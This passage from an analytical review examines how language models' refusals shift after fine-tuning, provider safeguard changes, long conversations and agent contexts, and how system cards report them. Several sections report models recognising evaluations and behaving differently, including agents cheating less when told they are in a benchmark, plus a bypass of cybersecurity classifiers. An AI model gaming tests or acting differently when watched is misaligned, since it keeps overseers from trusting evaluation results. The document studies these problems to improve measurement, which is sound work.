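A developer may not need a full theory to find out which examples are risky. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes a method that gives each training example a score. The team first fine-tunes one copy of the model on unsafe answers and another on preferences for safe ones. The resulting weight changes define a danger direction and a safety direction. For each example z, the team computes the weight change from a single training step and scales it to length 1 in each weight matrix m. The risk score is

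Σₘ [uₘ(z) · dₘ − uₘ(z) · sₘ],

where uₘ is the scaled change, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix. A high score means that the example pushes the model more towards the dangerous copy than towards the safe one.

To test the scores, the team ranked the examples in Dolly and Alpaca by score, took five groups of 1,000 at even steps down each ranking, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table shows each model's share of unsafe responses to one set of harmful questions when the danger direction is built from BeaverTails.

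| Model and data | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 19.1% | 18.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 65.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
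| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 30.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Including tests with a second danger direction, the groups came out in the predicted order in 10 of 12 tests. A random order has a 1 in 120 chance of being right. None of the five competing methods predicted the order correctly in more than one of six tests. The gradient ranking that He and colleagues tried on Llama 2 in 2024 failed on Qwen3-8B, where the Dolly group it ranked riskiest produced 3.5% unsafe responses and the one it ranked least risky produced 15.6%.

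The advantage is smaller if a developer only wants to separate the highest group from the lowest. The average gap between them was 49.9 percentage points, compared with 43.8 for a reward model that rated the safety of each example without using gradients.

The method ranks groups of training examples by risk but doesn't predict how often a model will give unsafe responses after training on them. The highest-risk Alpaca group led to 30.0% unsafe responses in one model and 65.8% in another. Scores from Qwen3-8B also correctly ordered the groups for models that weren't used in the scoring, namely the Qwen3 versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. However, even the lowest-risk group left Llama-3.1-8B with 28.0% unsafe responses. The team compared examples only within a dataset, so the results don't show whether a developer could use the scores to choose between, say, a medical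 and a legal dataset.

Computing the scores also requires some training. Besides the two reference copies, the method needs a starting point at which safety is sensitive to weight changes. The team found one partly by searching through checkpoints from fine-tuning. With a less sensitive starting point, the gap for Qwen3-8B on Dolly shrank from 68.7 to 37.3 points, and the groups were no longer in order.

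### Choosing data within a drift budget

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, use the same quadratic form as Springer and colleagues to choose training data. The developer supplies examples of the target task and a reference set of prompts on which the model should not change. If g is the gradient of the target task and F the Fisher matrix for the reference prompts, the method looks for the weight change that

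maximises −g · Δθ, subject to ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ρ and a limit on the length of Δθ.

The constant ρ limits unwanted change. When both limits apply, the best change is proportional to −(F + αI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix and α depends on the two limits. For example, if the task would benefit equally from two directions with sensitivities of 25 and 1, and α = 1, the best change is 13 times as large in the second direction. The method then picks the training examples whose combined gradients come closest to this change.

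Jung and colleagues compared the method with random selection and three other selection methods in four settings, with three seeds each. In the medical setting, the method raised accuracy on the target exam by 1.5 points, compared with 2.1 to 3.9 for the others, but it lowered the score on a truthfulness test by 3.8 points, compared with 6.2 to 8.3. In the coding setting, a measure of stereotyping rose by an average of 0.15 with the method and 0.54 with random selection. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.66 and 0.52, so that difference could easily be chance.

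They also checked whether predicted drift matched the drift they measured on held-out reference prompts. Across budgets, the rank correlation between the two was 0.967 in the medical setting and 0.670 in one with emotional-support conversations. The method had the lowest predicted drift on all five models tested, which came from two families, but the lowest measured drift on only two of the models. The prediction ranks budgets within a setting better than it ranks methods.

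None of the main tests measured refusals. The reference sets concerned bias, truthfulness, mathematics and general knowledge. A developer could use harmful prompts as the reference set, and a result in the paper would then limit the damage. If D is the average divergence between the old and new response probabilities on those prompts, the average increase in the probability of any unwanted kind of response is at most

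√(D/2).

This bound is the closest these papers come to a forecast for a single category, but it only limits how much compliance can rise. To guarantee a rise of no more than one percentage point, D would have to stay below 0.0002 for the whole response. Ordinary changes in wording could push D above that even if the model still refused every request it refused before.

### Predictions from the text of the data

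Judging the risk from the text of a dataset would take much less compute. Pandey, Simko and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on six datasets for *Accidental Vulnerability*, a paper they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They compared 13 features of the text with the success rate of three automated attacks. The attacks tended to succeed more often when the dataset had more toxic language in its prompts (a rank correlation of 0.71) and responses (0.70), and when its responses were longer.

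Two of the six datasets consisted of harmful requests with answers. Training on these raised the average attack success rate from 18.8% to 42.5% for one and 61.7% for the other. After training on the other four, it was between 20.0% and 21.7%. The correlations therefore mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless data. The percentages are consistent with a test of 80 prompts per attack. If that was the test size, the largest rise among the harmless datasets was seven more successes in 240 attempts, which is well within chance.

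The reported significance is also overstated. The p-values match those for 18 independent observations, one for each pairing of dataset and attack, but there were only six sets of text features. With six observations, a correlation of 0.71 has a p-value above 0.1. Pandey and colleagues also did not test predictions on new data or compare their predictor with a simpler one.

People and language models can also read a dataset and guess how training on it will change a model. To test this, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched automatically for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour outside the dataset's subject. They found 6,575, covering eight behaviours such as recommending self-harm. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine-learning researchers identified an induced behaviour in 63% of trials and a leading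 language model did so in 86% (guessing would give 50%). Readers might do better on typical data, because the search favoured datasets whose effects are hard to foresee. The test did not ask them to predict how often a behaviour would occur.

The problem also arises at leading companies. Ye and colleagues cite the training of Claude Opus 4.7, where Anthropic says a business-skills dataset made the deployed model more dishonest.

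A model's activations can contain information that a description of the training goal lacks. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models on each of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, one at a time, and measured how training on each value affected the others. Similarity between two values' written descriptions hardly predicted the effect (a rank correlation of 0.05). Similarity between activations, recorded before any of this training, predicted it better (0.45), though the ceiling for predictors of this kind is about 0.89. The method forecasts changes before training on several models, but it ranks shifts in values and does not predict refusals.

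### What a useful forecast would have to state

A developer deciding whether to run a fine-tune needs a more specific forecast, such as "After two epochs of LoRA on this dataset, this model will refuse between 70% and 85% of our sample of fraud requests, with 80% probability." The forecast has to specify the starting model, data, training settings and checkpoint, because each has changed the result in experiments. It also has to specify the prompts, sampling settings and grader, and whether it covers refusals or safe responses, which Lee and colleagues measure separately.

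*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) measures how much a model worsens on each safety example and compares that with a threshold, because an average can hide a serious failure on a few prompts. A good forecast would also give the share of prompts expected to cross such a threshold.

To score such forecasts, researchers would record them before training and then run the fine-tune with several seeds. One standard score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The forecast of 70% to 85% would score 15 if the model refused 78% of the requests and 115 if it refused 60%. A forecast of 0% to 100% would always contain the result, but it would score 100. Over many forecasts, about 80% of the results should fall inside their intervals. In the repeated fine-tunes by Fraser and colleagues, the seed alone moved compliance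 by a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation, a well-calibrated 80% interval for a single run would be at least 10 points wide, so a much narrower one would be suspect.

The forecast would also have to beat simple guesses. Across the 16 combinations of model and data that Seth and colleagues tested, guessing no change in the average refusal rate would have been off by 23.5 percentage points on average. Guessing the average change that the same data caused in the other models would have been off by 10.7 points on average, and by 47 in the worst case. *TuneAhead* (2026) predicts how well a model will learn its new task from statistics of the data and a short trial run, but cautions against using its method as a safety filter. A similar trial run that measured refusals in each category could compete with the simple guesses if early training resembles the rest.

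## Observations of assistants in use

A company that builds a product on another company's model may see the model's refusals change without doing any training itself. The provider can release a new version, edit the system prompt or retune a classifier. The model's responses can also change when a conversation gets long. Evidence of these changes comes from providers' announcements, users' reports and repeated tests of commercial models.

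### New versions and edited instructions

In an early comparison from 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same 100 sensitive questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, and its refusals became shorter. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%, though that is a difference of only six questions. Williams and colleagues showed in their release forecasts that newer models, in the GPT-5 series, also change between versions.

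Editing the system prompt can have a large effect on refusals without a new model version, as Llama 2's results on XSTest showed. Claude Opus 4.1 refused a rating task through its website but not through its programming interface, possibly because the two use different system prompts or because only one of them uses a filter.

### The safeguards around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Two customers could therefore send the same request to identical weights and get different results.

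When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 openly passed it to a less capable model. When another safeguard detected work on building frontier language models, it made the answer less effective without telling the user. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Anthropic had disclosed this safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

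Outsiders would have struggled to discover this by using the product. Someone would need to sample about 10,000 requests at random from that traffic to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. The response would look like an ordinary poor answer, and a grader counting refusals would score it as compliance.

Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic soon announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would receive a reason. Anthropic explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can target a narrower set of requests and produce "very few false positives". Anthropic also told Goldman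 that users "may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers". Anthropic gave no number in either statement, so customers could expect more false positives but could not tell how many more.

Amazon researchers found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and US export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model on 12 June. Before restoring access on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

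For biology, the boundary moved the other way after Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should catch and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks then fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. That figure is relative, so it would fit a fall from 10% of requests to 1.5%, or from 1% to 0.15%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use content, but the drop in fallbacks does not measure how many harmful requests now get through.

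The provider can move such a boundary in two ways. In simplified form, a classifier gives each request a score c(x) for how harmful it looks and blocks it when

c(x) > τ,

where τ is a threshold the provider sets. Lowering τ blocks more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Anthropic calls the harmless region that it deliberately blocks a "safety margin", and says it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Retraining the classifier changes c(x) itself, which can free harmless requests without letting through more harmful ones, if the new scores separate the two better.

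Because a flagged request goes to another model, the refusal rate may barely register the change. If a(x) is the chance that the classifier flags a request, and p_F and p_O are the compliance probabilities of Fable 5 and the fallback model, the user gets an answer with probability

[1 − a(x)] · p_F(x) + a(x) · p_O(x).

Suppose the stronger model answers a harmless debugging question 99% of the time (p_F = 0.99), and the weaker model that handles flagged questions answers it 97% of the time (p_O = 0.97). If a retuned classifier flags the question 30% of the time instead of 2%, the chance of no answer rises only from 1.0% to 1.6%, but the weaker model writes fifteen times as many of the replies. A developer has to record fallbacks separately to notice this change.

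Independent testers face the same difficulty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on attempts to evaluate Fable 5, says any score taken with the classifiers running is a "moving target" because Anthropic can retune them at any time. A score taken without them applies to a product the public cannot use.

### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The company explained that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows.

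The weights stay the same during a conversation, so what changes is the input. At the user's message number t, the model receives

xₜ = (s, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, uₜ),

where s is the system prompt, the u's are the user's messages and the a's are the model's own replies. The compliance probability p(xₜ) can therefore differ from the probability for the same last message sent alone. A benchmark of single prompts measures only the case t = 1.

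Some failures would occur late in long conversations even if nothing weakened. If every reply had the same 0.1% chance of breaking the rules, a user who sent 200 messages would have an 18% chance of receiving at least one such reply. A developer could distinguish this from a real weakening by sending the last message of a long conversation many times, with and without the earlier messages, and comparing the failure rates. OpenAI's statement describes a weakening but gives no failure rates by conversation length.

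OpenAI also said in the same statement that ChatGPT had let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated the content's severity, and that the company was adjusting the thresholds. A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, so a different model might write the reply.

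An update to GPT-5 then raised the share of suicide-related responses that met OpenAI's standard from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI put the updated model's reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95%. Those figures cover supportive replies as well as refusals. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes further changes for cases where signs of risk emerge only gradually. A user who sent the same messages in August 2025 and again in summer 2026 could have encountered different thresholds, a different model or both.

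### Long contexts in agents

An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or an email program. The results accumulate in the model's context, the text it can take into account at once. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how a long context affects an agent's refusals.

The team used 44 harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, and their harmless counterparts. Each task came with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that the models could do it easily in a short context. The team then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task, using random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task's category, or descriptions of other tasks. A model labelled refusals, and a scoring rubric measured how much of each task the agent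 completed. The team ran every condition with at least three random seeds.

The table shows what happened when random tokens followed the task.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to about 10%, or to half the original rate | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the maximum context length | Fell by 10 points |
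| GPT-5 | Very high, with no fall up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

Two figures appear for Grok 4 Fast because the paper is inconsistent. Its abstract reports that the refusal rate falls to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but its results section describes the rate as half its original level, which would be about 40%.

Changes in how often the models refused did not reliably indicate changes in safety here. GPT-4.1-nano refused more as it lost the ability to do harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. It refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, even though its performance was still falling. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but its performance collapsed on both harmful and harmless tasks.

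The results by category are even less regular. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 10% to 20% of tasks in most categories at every context length, and 0% in disinformation and copyright. The team reports that Grok 4 Fast's refusals diverged sharply between categories as the context grew, although its performance on harmless tasks collapsed in all of them at once, between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano began refusing more in financial fraud and illegal activities at around 50,000 tokens, earlier than in other categories. No category was the most or least affected in every model.

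The 44 tasks are split among eight categories, an average of 5.5 each, so one refused task changes a category's refusal rate by about 18 percentage points. DeepSeek's refusal rates of 10% to 20% therefore represent roughly one refusal per category. Even its 0% for copyright is compatible with a true refusal rate of about 40%, by the zero-failure formula. Extra seeds do not help much, since they repeat the same tasks. The study can show that long contexts change an agent's refusals, but it can hardly show which category changes first.

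Some agents also refused only after calling a tool. These cases are counted as refusals even though the agent may have finished a harmful search before declining to post the result. These delayed refusals were a small share overall, but a longer context increased that share, especially in Grok 4 Fast.

GPT-5 often proposed a harmless alternative instead of refusing outright. The team's usual grader missed this, so they switched to a stronger model with stricter instructions. They also reached the models through commercial interfaces, so some refusals could have come from a provider's filter. Random-token padding is unlike the logs and documents that fill a working agent's context. GPT-4.1-nano's performance fell less when the padding was coherent text or came before the task. Because the padding surrounds a single request, the study does not test the gradual conversations that OpenAI described.

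### When a model recognises a test

All these measurements rely on a model treating a test prompt as it would a user's message, but recent models often notice that they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Chow reported in June 2026 that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models within a few months (*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*).

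Recognition distorts a refusal rate only if it changes what the model does. Let q_T be the share of test prompts that the model takes for a test, and q_U the share of users' prompts that it takes for one. If it complies with probability p₁ when it suspects a test and p₀ when it does not, compliance in use exceeds compliance in the test by

(q_T − q_U)(p₀ − p₁),

provided the prompts are otherwise alike. With q_T = 0.96, q_U = 0.05, p₁ = 1% and p₀ = 3%, the test would show 1.1% compliance and users would see 2.9%. If p₀ and p₁ are equal, the difference is zero however often the model recognises the test. The 96% figure bears only on q_T.

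There is some evidence about the other factor, but it concerns cheating on a task, not refusing a user's request. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding one line to a task that tempts a model to cheat, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The paper describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

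In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test measured raised its success rate substantially, and naming the wrong objective lowered it. A model that guesses wrongly what a test is for could therefore look less safe than it is.

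Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

None of these studies measured whether a model refuses ordinary harmful requests more often when it suspects a test. The UK institute did count refusals in one experiment, which asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. To learn whether suspicion contributed to that rate, researchers would have to vary the signs of a test while keeping the task the same.

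Developers can make tests more like real use by replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did to forecast misbehaviour before a release. OpenAI reports that this seems to significantly reduce models' awareness that they are being tested. Outside evaluators can seldom do the same, because OpenAI and other developers usually cannot share private conversations.

### What users and outsiders can see

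Outsiders cannot see the provider's logs, so they rely heavily on user reports. A writer for Android Authority reported that Claude Sonnet 5 objected to a creative scenario, then went along with it without comment when given the same prompts in a new conversation. Anyone who saw those two results a month apart might conclude that Anthropic had relaxed the model, but an unchanged model can produce both.

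Many user reports together are not much easier to interpret than one. In 2026, users of Google's AI Studio complained that its filters had become stricter, in the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*. Someone who appeared to be a Google employee replied as if the problem were a burst of error messages that the team should fix. Users answered that they were complaining about blocked text. Nobody in the thread established whether the filter, the model or the display had changed. Some users suspected that the filter was stricter with Russian, which a tester could check by sending matched prompts in Russian and another language.

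Complaints are also a biased sample. A novelist whose harmless scene is blocked has a reason to complain on a forum, but people who receive an answer the model should have withheld usually have no reason to report it. Complaints are therefore better evidence of over-refusal than of lost refusals. Their number also depends on how many people use the product and whether they notice the block. Making Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible could have produced more complaints even if the safeguard had flagged the same requests.

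A customer can get better evidence by sending a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals, taking several responses to each, and keeping the full text so that one grader can label all of it later. Requesting a dated version of the model also helps, because an undated name may lead to different weights the next month. Of the four models in the long-context study, only GPT-4.1-nano had a date in its name. Repeated tests can show that a product's refusals have changed, but usually not which layer changed them. Fable 5's visible fallbacks help a little, because the customer can now tell a classifier's block from a refusal the model wrote.

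## What developers claim about refusals and what the evidence supports

An assistant's provider can test each layer of the product separately, which its customers cannot do. It publishes some of the results in a system card when it releases a model. OpenAI and Anthropic report refusals differently in these cards, and many of their figures come from test conditions that users never encounter.

### Refusal figures in system cards

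OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests relevant to refusals. The card covers the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, two months before GPT-6.2.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | Safeguards outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | Difficult conversations based on real traffic | A response and actions that OpenAI's policies allow | Off |
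| Self-harm and violence | Conversations in which usually no single message reveals the danger | Recognising the danger and responding safely | Also tested with safety signals from other conversations |
| Fixed adversarial prompts | Prompts written by other models to defeat earlier GPT models | A refusal to give unsafe help | Off |
| Adaptive attackers | Exchanges in which the attacker reacts to each answer | No unsafe help in any of n attempts | Off |

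The first test counts safe completions, so it does not produce a refusal rate. OpenAI turns off the outer safeguards to check that the model behaves safely without them. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but they do not measure how often the product would withhold an answer.

A single score also covers several refusal boundaries. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, and to apply stricter limits for users it believes are under 18. The probability that the model complies with a given prompt can therefore differ between two accounts, even when the weights are identical.

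The comparison with older models favours the new one because OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally safe models each fail, independently, on a random 10% of prompts. If the test keeps only the prompts on which the older model failed, the older model fails on all of them and the newer one on 10%. OpenAI acknowledges this effect for its fixed adversarial prompts. The effect is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's report elsewhere that, in its cybersecurity tests of this kind, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59% of the time.

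Readers also can't track one category over time by copying figures from successive system cards. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with later ones. A card's figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the fixed adversarial prompts and notes that a drop in one image test was not statistically significant. Its description of the Production Benchmarks omits the number of prompts and the grader's error rate. The number of prompts matters when comparing close scores. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* cites an example from OpenAI's October 2026 card for GPT-6 Sol, in which the new model scored 0.980 on prompts about severe biological and chemical threats and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.954. If these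 scores are shares of safe responses, failures fell from 4.6% to 2.0%. A test would need about 740 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newest pair as one model with different safeguards, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In the card for the previous pair, Anthropic reported its standard safety tests for Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, and called the results mixed compared with Mythos 5. Most customers used Fable 5.1, whose classifiers Anthropic had set to block some harmless requests as a precaution.

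Anthropic's summaries often compare a model with its predecessor in words. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 performed "comparably" to Opus 4.8, with high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and little over-refusal. One category can also include both allowed and blocked requests. According to the same card, Opus 5's safeguards allow the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same search in compiled programs, a method attackers use more often. The claim that Opus 5 "refuses to find software vulnerabilities" would therefore be true only for compiled programs.

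Anthropic reported that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones. If Anthropic had reported only the first result, a general increase in refusals would have looked like better judgement. Google's 2025 model cards for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 reported automated safety results as percentage changes from the previous model, and customers can't tell from those figures how often the model refuses.

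Outside testers usually measure the whole product, which can refuse far more often than the model alone. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI, an evaluation company. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, with the switch recorded in a separate log entry. Vals AI published one score that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure, while Artificial Analysis published a single blended score.

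### A category that a new version stopped refusing

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the clearest recent case of a leading model losing its refusals in one category. Three weeks before release, OpenAI gave SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological risks, several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with the biology classifiers off.

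One of SecureBio's benchmarks tests whether an agent can help someone evade the checks companies run on synthetic DNA orders. With the classifiers off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, while the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused 2.1%. The variant sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, and SecureBio warns that such help could still work for harmful sequences. A grader that looked only for dangerous sequences could have rated these responses safe.

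SecureBio reported preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November it received updated variants from OpenAI, and with the classifiers off, the model again refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards blocked every request both before and after the repair, so someone who tested only those would not have known that one layer had failed.

The new perfect score has limits too. A test would need at least 47 requests to produce a figure of 2.1%. If the benchmark had 47, a perfect score would be compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 6% on similar requests.

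Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw the models become less resistant to adversarial prompts. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly fixed. The SecureBio result and OpenAI's finding both show that a new version of a leading model can lose refusals its predecessor had, and that testing before release can catch the loss, at least when someone has chosen to test that category.

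### Where refusals enter a safety case

A developer can't conclude from a refusal rate alone that a product is safe enough to release. It also has to consider how many people would misuse the product, what help the product would give them and what other safeguards would stop them. A safety case sets this out as a structured argument, with evidence for each step.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (February 2025) gives guidance for this kind of argument. Under this guidance, the developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, such as keeping a certain kind of person from getting a certain kind of help. It then describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, and plans how to reassess them after release. Finally, it argues that the evidence and plan are sufficient, preferably with outside review.

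Later that year, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues worked through a hypothetical example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. In it, a developer hires testers to get harmful help from the product and estimates how much effort this takes. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to calculate how much that effort would discourage misuse. It repeats the estimate during deployment so that it can respond when the safeguards weaken.

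In a much simplified form, the expected number of harmful events per year is

R = N · s · u,

where N is the number of people who try to misuse the product, s is the share who get the help they want, and u is the added chance that someone with that help causes harm. With N = 200, s = 5% and u = 0.1%, R is 0.01, or one event per century. If s rises to 50%, R rises to one event per decade. Refusals affect this calculation mainly through s, and so do classifiers and account bans. Identity checks can reduce N for the most capable versions.

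A model's refusals matter less when another layer stops most of its harmful responses. If an output classifier catches 99% of them and the model's own compliance rises from 1% to 97.9%, as in the first GPT-6.2 variant, the share of harmful requests that the product answers rises from 0.01% to 0.98%. A test of the whole product with 48 harmful requests would miss the change about 62% of the time.

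This calculation assumes that the classifier is equally likely to catch every harmful response. If the requests that get past the model also tend to get past the classifier, two layers that each fail 1% of the time could together let through as much as 1%, instead of 0.01%. A safety case that multiplies the two rates therefore needs evidence that the layers fail independently. The report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards that combine model alignment, blocking and monitoring. OpenAI also uses offline detection to find and disrupt misuse after the fact. This works on a longer timescale than refusals, so it can catch a person whose individual requests looked harmless.

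Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument of this form about a different danger, models that act against their developers' intentions. It sets out eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. One claim is that undiscovered severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and one limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Readers can see which claim a new finding would undermine, which they could not do with a table of refusal rates. But a phrase like "very unlikely" is hard to check against later events unless the developer attaches a number to it.

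### Who answers for a tuned model

A safety case covers the product the developer tested. Fine-tuning replaces the model in that product, and both the law and the terms of fine-tuning services leave much of the retesting to the customer.

Some providers avoid the problem by not offering fine-tuning. Neither GPT-6.2 model supports it, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese article on the release. Customers who want a tuned model have to choose another one, such as an older commercial model or one with downloadable weights.

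Where OpenAI does offer fine-tuning, it tests each finished model in 13 safety categories, including hate, self-harm and illicit advice, according to its fine-tuning guide as of 2025. If too many examples fail in one category, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. These tests protect against a broad loss of refusals in the categories OpenAI chose, but they probably would not have caught the loss of fair-lending refusals in the credit-risk experiment.

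There may be no such check when a model's weights can be downloaded. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 provides the model without warranty and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce that risk. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

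OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), one of the required documents, names OpenAI Ireland as the provider and states that GPT-6 Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. It identifies where the original model's training data came from and also covers all later releases in the model's life cycle, but a customer could not use it to learn whether a later release refuses the same requests.

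A customer who fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 set an indicative threshold, which a modification crosses if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the customer cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. A customer who crosses the threshold generally has to document only the modification, but takes on the full duties for systemic risk if the original model poses such risk.

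Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6 · n · T,

where n is the number of weights and T the number of tokens processed in training. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.2 × 10²³ operations and a threshold of 2.4 × 10²³. Three epochs on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each take about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The customer would have to do more than 300,000 times as much training to count as the provider of a general-purpose model.

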